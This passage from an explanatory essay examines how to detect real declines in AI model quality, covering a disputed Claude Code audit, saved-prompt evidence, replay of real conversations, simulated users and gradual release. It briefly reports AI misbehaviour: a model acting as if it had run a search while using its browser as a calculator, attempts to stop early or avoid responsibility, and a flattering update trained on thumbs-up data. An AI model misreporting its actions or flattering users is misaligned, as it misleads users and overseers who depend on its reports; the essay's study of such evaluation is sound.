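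Some of the audit's most widely repeated figures are its weakest. A script that flagged the model's attempts to stop early or avoid responsibility recorded 173 cases after March 8 and none before. But the user wrote the script in response to this behaviour, so it couldn't have caught earlier cases unless he had run it on the old logs. The counts for the separate categories also add up to 149, not 173.

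The audit also reports that requests to Anthropic's servers rose 80-fold between February and March, while the user sent about 5,600 prompts each month. But it counts only 1,498 requests for February. Every prompt needs at least one request, so most of February's requests must be missing from the count, and the 80-fold figure is far too high.

The claim that Anthropic rationed thinking at busy times has a similar flaw. The typical signature was 8.8 times as long in the best hour of the day as in the worst, compared with 2.6 times before the reasoning was hidden. But the best hour has only 13 blocks of reasoning. Without the two hours that have fewer than 100 blocks each, the ratio falls to 2.6, the same as before.

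*Thinking Depth Regression* concludes that the measured behaviour matters more than the audit's explanation of the cause. This is right for interruptions and edits to unread files, which rose so steeply that the change in workload seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, though it gives the other measurements too much weight. Anthropic has confirmed Laurenzo's claim that Claude Code had got worse in March, but the claims about when the decline began and what caused it remain unproven.

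News coverage mixed strong and weak evidence in the same way. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of programming tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and around 30% for OpenAI's models. These results show a large gap between companies but almost no decline between the two Claude models. The article also reports that another security firm's chief executive put the fall in Claude's code quality at 47%, but it doesn't explain how his team measured this.

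Users can also misjudge a decline by not believing it happened. Nolan reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users felt "gaslit", and some cancelled their subscriptions. One developer said he was made to question the quality of his own work. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that Anthropic amplified speculation by saying little during those weeks. A theory that Anthropic had weakened Claude to save scarce computing power persisted after the company's explanation and denials.

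### What turns a complaint into evidence

A complaint is evidence of a decline only to the extent that it would be less likely if the model had not declined. "It has become stupid lately" does not meet this standard, because a popular product attracts such posts every week whether or not the model has declined. For this reason, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the early reports of March 2026 from normal variation in feedback, and the same must have been true of most complaints about GPT-4 and Gemini.

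A saved prompt is far more informative. Suppose a user saved a prompt that succeeded in all ten attempts in March, then sends it ten more times in April with the same settings and gets three successes. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would occur about three times in 1,000. This calculation holds only if the user picked the prompt before seeing the April results. Someone who tries 300 old prompts and reports the worst one will probably find an apparent decline even if the model hasn't changed.

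The record also has to include successes to show how often the model fails. Cherny's five sessions contained invented facts on turns without reasoning, but nobody published how many turns without reasoning had been correct. If the model skips reasoning on thousands of easy turns and gets nearly all of them right, five bad sessions are little evidence of how often adaptive thinking fails. The five sessions were still enough to rule out one explanation, because Anthropic could use the session identifiers to look up the effort setting instead of guessing. Anthropic says it could find and fix the faults because users sent such reports or posted specific examples that others could reproduce.

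## How to test for declines that users would notice

Users can document a decline with saved prompts and session identifiers only after they have experienced it. A company can find many declines earlier, but no single test covers every cause. The procedure in this table compares an old and a new version of a model or product, starting with tests that affect no users. Customers who build on a company's model can do every step that doesn't require access to other people's conversations.

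| What the tester does | Missed decline it can reveal | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks both versions the same items many times | Losses that cancel against gains | Model use | The items are unlike users' requests |
| Reports results by kind of request | A decline in a kind the test has little of | More items of the rare kinds | The fault cuts across the chosen kinds |
| Limits the fall on the worst-affected items | A few very large losses | Little extra | Chance picks some of the worst items |
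| Tests the exact public build | Faults in the product around the model | Slower runs that are harder to repeat | The fault needs a state the test never reaches |
| Replays real conversations, with consent | Requests the test's authors didn't think of | Privacy work and new software | Nobody answers the new reply |
| Holds whole conversations with simulated users | Errors over many turns | Model use, and checks against real people | The simulated users are too cooperative |
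| Releases to a small random group first | More attempts, more abandoned tasks | Delay, and running two versions | The harm is rare or appears later |
| Monitors sessions after release | Faults that begin between releases | Privacy work | Users' tasks change too |

### Comparing the versions offline

Each item needs repeated replies from both versions. With 50 replies per item, Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes across their nine comparisons, none of which their statistical test would have detected from single replies. If the old version always answers an item correctly and the tester collects ten replies from each version, the new one must fail five times before Fisher's exact test gives a p-value below 0.05. With 50 replies each, six failures are enough. A tester who checks hundreds of items needs somewhat larger differences to limit false alarms.

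Xu and Wu sent 90,000 requests to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests used about 141 million tokens, which would cost about $1,400 at an assumed price of $10 per million. A tester could save roughly half of that by asking every item ten times and then collecting 50 new replies only for items that seem to have changed, but would miss some smaller declines.

The same replies also show how accuracy changed for each kind of request. Between GPT-5.4 and Sol, accuracy on the knowledge questions rose by 3.8 points. It rose by 8.4 points on questions the benchmark labels easy but by only 0.1 on those it labels hard, so someone who asks only hard questions gained almost nothing. Results for very small groups are misleading, though. Accuracy on military science fell by 27.5 points with GPT-5.5 and then rose by 16 with Sol, but that group has only four questions. A company should therefore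 choose which kinds of request to compare, and collect enough items for each, before it sees any results.

A limit on declines among the worst-affected items stops a company from accepting a few very large losses because everything else improved slightly. For example, the company might reject any update that lowers pass probability by an average of more than 15 points among the worst-affected tenth of items. Some items will land in that tenth by chance, so the tester can use 25 of each item's 50 replies to pick the tenth and the other 25 to measure the decline. This tends to filter out declines caused by unlucky replies while keeping real ones. The 15-point limit is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable and can't be derived from statistics.

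The number of tokens used per request needs a limit too. According to Xu and Wu, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said in July 2026 that before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, his team had focused on average and median usage and missed cases where usage was much higher. Xu and Wu found a similar pattern on the instruction-following prompts. The median request used 13% more tokens with Sol than with GPT-5.5, but the 95th percentile rose by 68%, from 3,339 tokens to 5,613.

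### Testing what users actually get

A model can pass all these tests while the product around it fails, so the tester has to repeat part of the comparison through the public product, with its system prompt, default settings and memory. After the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, Anthropic said more of its staff would use the exact public build instead of the version for testing new features. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to continue measuring the effect of each line in the prompt by removing it.

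Removing lines one at a time takes many replies and can still miss problems caused by combinations of lines. If a system prompt has 100 lines and each test takes 2,000 replies, one pass takes 200,000 replies per model. Testing all 4,950 pairs of lines would take almost ten million. According to Anthropic, the length limit lowered coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, so a company also has to test the whole build as users will receive it.

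A test must also recreate the conditions in which a fault occurs. The bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning, for instance, appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Testers can list such conditions and recreate them, for example by resuming an old session or using an account with a year of stored memories.

Faults can also start between releases, as the misrouting on Anthropic's servers did. In September 2025, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and had developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a check takes very little compute and can detect a stray Thai word even when the rest of the answer is correct.

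### Replaying real conversations

Any test set a company writes itself will lack some of the requests people make. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI tests new models on real requests instead. It picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeps each conversation up to that message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to check how well the pre-release results predicted the model's behaviour.

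OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The median forecast of a rate was off by a factor of 1.5.

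Some forecasts were much worse. For GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. It predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test system and the real product, rather than from changes in what people asked. If OpenAI has trouble reproducing its own product closely enough, others will too.

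So far, OpenAI has published replay results on misbehaviour, but not on user effort. It says replay could measure any property of a deployed model, but the new model writes only one reply, and the user's next recorded message responds to the original reply. Replay therefore can't show whether the user would have needed another attempt. A grader could still check whether the new reply ignores something the user said three turns earlier.

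OpenAI doesn't expect to use replays to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Anthropic's misrouting was far more common, affecting 0.8% of requests, but a replay would have revealed it only if the replay had run on the servers that received the misrouted requests.

Consent and privacy also limit which users' problems replay can reveal. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The sample excluded temporary chats, business accounts, the API, Codex and every conversation with an attached file. It could have included the bookkeeper's session, because she pasted in her formula instead of attaching her workbook. Many automated workflows run through the API, so the sample leaves out some of the users most exposed to an update.

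OpenAI acknowledges that evaluators outside the companies generally can't get private conversations. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, so outsiders can use this method to get a rough warning but not a precise measurement.

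### How well simulated users stand in for people

To count attempts before release, someone has to answer the model, and a user simulator is much cheaper than a person. Chang and colleagues built one from GPT-4o, which played a person with a multiple-choice question to answer. They then fine-tuned it on their participants' real conversations about 237 questions and tested it on others. For each test question, they compared the accuracy of simulated users with that of real people:

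| Predictor of people's accuracy with the model | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full question | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulator without fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulator after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning raised the correlation by 22 points for GPT-4o and 26 for Llama. Before fine-tuning, the simulator was less accurate than testing the model without a simulated user, because it couldn't reproduce people's mistakes and so greatly overestimated their accuracy. After fine-tuning, it was still only slightly better than testing the model alone for Llama. A correlation of 0.65 accounts for about 42% of the variation between questions, although some of the rest is noise, since a question could have as few as five human answers. Chang and colleagues trained and tested the simulator on the same kinds of question, so it may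 do worse on other tasks.

Simulated users are often too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. The simulators gave more of their information at the start, expressed uncertainty less often, and tended to change course quietly instead of objecting when the AI agent made a mistake. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for similarity to people, while people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The agent also succeeded more often with simulators than with people. A company that relied on simulators could therefore approve an update that handles vague or annoyed customers worse.

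Results also depend on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that this choice changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Using the same simulator to test both versions reduces this problem, but it doesn't correct for simulators imitating some users worse than others. In this study, they were worst at imitating speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

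Average accuracy can hide a user simulator's errors as easily as a model's. In *Words or Deeds?* (October 2026), Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested how well eight models predicted the choices of 42 students in a game. In each round, a student could talk with an AI agent, then chose to cooperate with it or betray it for a chance at more points. In rounds where the student had announced a choice, showing the models the conversation raised their average accuracy only from 73% to 74%. But accuracy rose from 76% to 95% when students kept their word, and fell from 65% to 17% when they broke it.

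The predictors also missed how students reacted to different agents. Students cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with an agreeable agent and 54.5% with an extraverted one, but the models predicted 64.5% and 63.1%. This was a low-stakes game, and the models predicted choices instead of playing users. The researchers still extend the warning to simulators. If a simulated user reacts almost the same way to two models with different manners, a company can't use it to learn whether a change of manner puts people off.

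One way to test methods for grading user simulators is to plant faults in a simulator and see which methods detect them. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults, for example by instructing the simulated user to approve broken work or to favour one agent. Of four existing grading methods, none detected more than six, and all four missed the favouritism. Some overall scores were even higher for the simulators that approved broken work. The researchers' own method detected all ten faults, but they designed it with these failures in mind. When they used it to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions, no simulator was best at everything.

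Simulated users are therefore most useful for finding conversations that go wrong, and a smaller trial with real people can then confirm those problems. A good result from simulated users alone is weak evidence that people will be satisfied.

### Criteria from the people who must accept the work

Tests can also grade results by the standards of the people who would have to accept them. Maintainers did this by hand for METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), but they can't do so for every new model. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for which maintainers write their criteria in advance.

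For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours per task on projects they maintain. A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score. Some criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related part of the code, a solution should fix both. Otherwise, the user would have to find the second bug and ask again.

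When FrontierCode 2.0 launched in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Some models also ranked differently than on version 1.1. SWE-2 was 2.4 points ahead of Grok 4.7 on 1.1 but 4.7 points behind it on 2.0. The new version has both larger tasks and stricter criteria, so either could be the reason.

The main drawback is the expert time required, which would exceed 4,000 hours for 100 such tasks. The score also doesn't show how long a person would need to make a rejected solution acceptable. But the approach isn't limited to programming. For formula repair, bookkeepers could write criteria such as that every product code in the list gets a price and that the original formula stays recognisable.

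### Gradual release and monitoring

In a gradual release, a small random group gets the new version first, and the company enlarges the group if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic has promised to do this for any change that could make Claude less capable, and to include a "soak period", in which the change runs for a while before the release expands. A gradual release is a good way to measure users' effort, such as how many attempts they make per task. If attempts per task have a standard deviation of 1, about 800 tasks per version, each from a different user, give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.14 in the average.

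Gradual release is much worse at revealing faults that affect few people. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first in 2025, and it still missed three faults. A trial of a few days also can't reveal harm that takes weeks to appear, so a company could keep a small random group of users on the old version for some months.

That group also makes monitoring easier, because signs of trouble change even when the model doesn't. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while a single model was in ChatGPT than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A company that compares this month's repeated requests with last month's will therefore get false alarms, most of which it can avoid by comparing both versions in the same week.

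When the counts show a problem, someone usually has to read sessions to find the cause. Privacy rules slowed Anthropic's investigation in 2025, and the company then planned better tools for looking into users' reports without weakening privacy. A reasonable compromise is for software to count signs of trouble in all sessions while engineers read only those that users submit. Engineers can find causes in submitted sessions, but they can't use them to estimate how common a fault is, because users seldom report a session that went well.

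### Whether the companies' remedies worked

There is little public evidence on whether Anthropic's remedies work. Its 2025 remedies mainly concerned its servers, but the 2026 faults were in the product. In 2026, Anthropic could confirm immediately that its API and servers were unaffected, possibly because of better monitoring, but its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. The faults lasted between 8 and 30 days before the first fixes in 2025, and between 4 and 34 days in 2026. They were too different for a close comparison, but these figures don't suggest that detection got faster. Anthropic announced the newer remedies in its April 2026 account, so that account can't show whether they worked.

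After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over qualitative findings, such as testers' unease, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to have volunteers try models before launch in some cases. Outsiders would rarely learn of a success, because a company that stops a bad update has no decline to explain. They do learn of failures, such as when the GPT-5.6 Sol team missed the users with very high usage, more than a year after OpenAI promised better offline evaluations and A/B tests. That problem concerned cost, though, not the behaviour covered by the promise to block launches.

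The evidence for replay is stronger because OpenAI published forecasts alongside outcomes. The audit would have found the calculator trick in GPT-5.1 before release, but this is only one success, identified in retrospect.

### When a sign of friction becomes a target

The numbers of turns, repeated requests and complaints are useful signs of friction as long as nobody is rewarded for lowering them. A team with a target of fewer turns can meet it by improving the replies, but also by making the model ask fewer questions or by letting users get discouraged and leave.

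In the earlier example, system B's replies are right half the time. If users try up to five times, they average 1.94 attempts per task and succeed on 96.9% of tasks. If they start giving up after two attempts, the average falls to 1.50 and the success rate to 75%. The team could report 23% fewer attempts per task, even though eight times as many tasks now fail.

It would be harder to mislead anyone with the number of attempts per solved task, counting the attempts of users who gave up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and users stop after *k* attempts, this is

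$$\frac{\text{average attempts}}{\text{final success}}=\frac{\bigl(1-(1-p)^k\bigr)/p}{1-(1-p)^k}=\frac{1}{p}$$

The result is 2 in both cases, so the measure doesn't improve when users give up sooner. It still depends on knowing which tasks were solved. If the bookkeeper accepts a wrong formula, the company will probably count her task as solved.

The GPT-4o update had the same problem with thumbs-up data, which OpenAI used both to train the model and to judge it. A company can reduce the risk by keeping at least one measure out of both training and staff targets. For example, a week after people use the model, it could ask a random sample of them whether the result had worked.

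### A release decision

Suppose a company has tested an update on 1,000 items, with 50 replies per item from each version, and then released it to a small random group. The figures are invented:

| Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the items | 82% | 82% |
| Items reliably worse | – | 6% |
| Items reliably better | – | 6% |
| Attempts per task | 1.40 | 1.54 |
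| Minutes per attempt | 5.0 | 4.5 |

If we also assume that users keep trying until they succeed, and that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, then the chance per attempt has fallen from 71% to 65%, although the benchmark average hasn't changed. Users' requests probably resemble the items that got worse more than those that got better.

The first use is a general chat assistant whose users read each reply and try again if it is wrong. The new version's replies are shorter, so the average task takes 6.9 minutes instead of 7.0 despite the extra attempts. The company can reasonably extend the release, but the share of tasks that need four or more attempts has risen from 2.3% to 4.3%, so it should keep the old version available and find out what those tasks have in common. If each attempt still took five minutes, the average task would take 7.7 minutes, and the company should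 hold the update back because users would be spending more time without any gain in accuracy.

The other use is an accounting firm's month-end procedure, which sends 20 fixed prompts through the API and passes the replies on without anyone reading them. Nobody retries, so attempts per task and reading time don't matter, but the 6% does. If the prompts are like a random sample of the test items, the chance that at least one has become reliably worse is

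$$1-0.94^{20}\approx 0.71$$

The firm kept only prompts that already worked, so the real chance may be higher and the improved items are of little use. It should stay on the old version for now and send each of its 20 prompts to each version 50 times, which takes 2,000 requests. It can then rewrite and retest the prompts that got worse, and switch once all 20 work, preferably well before the company retires the old version.
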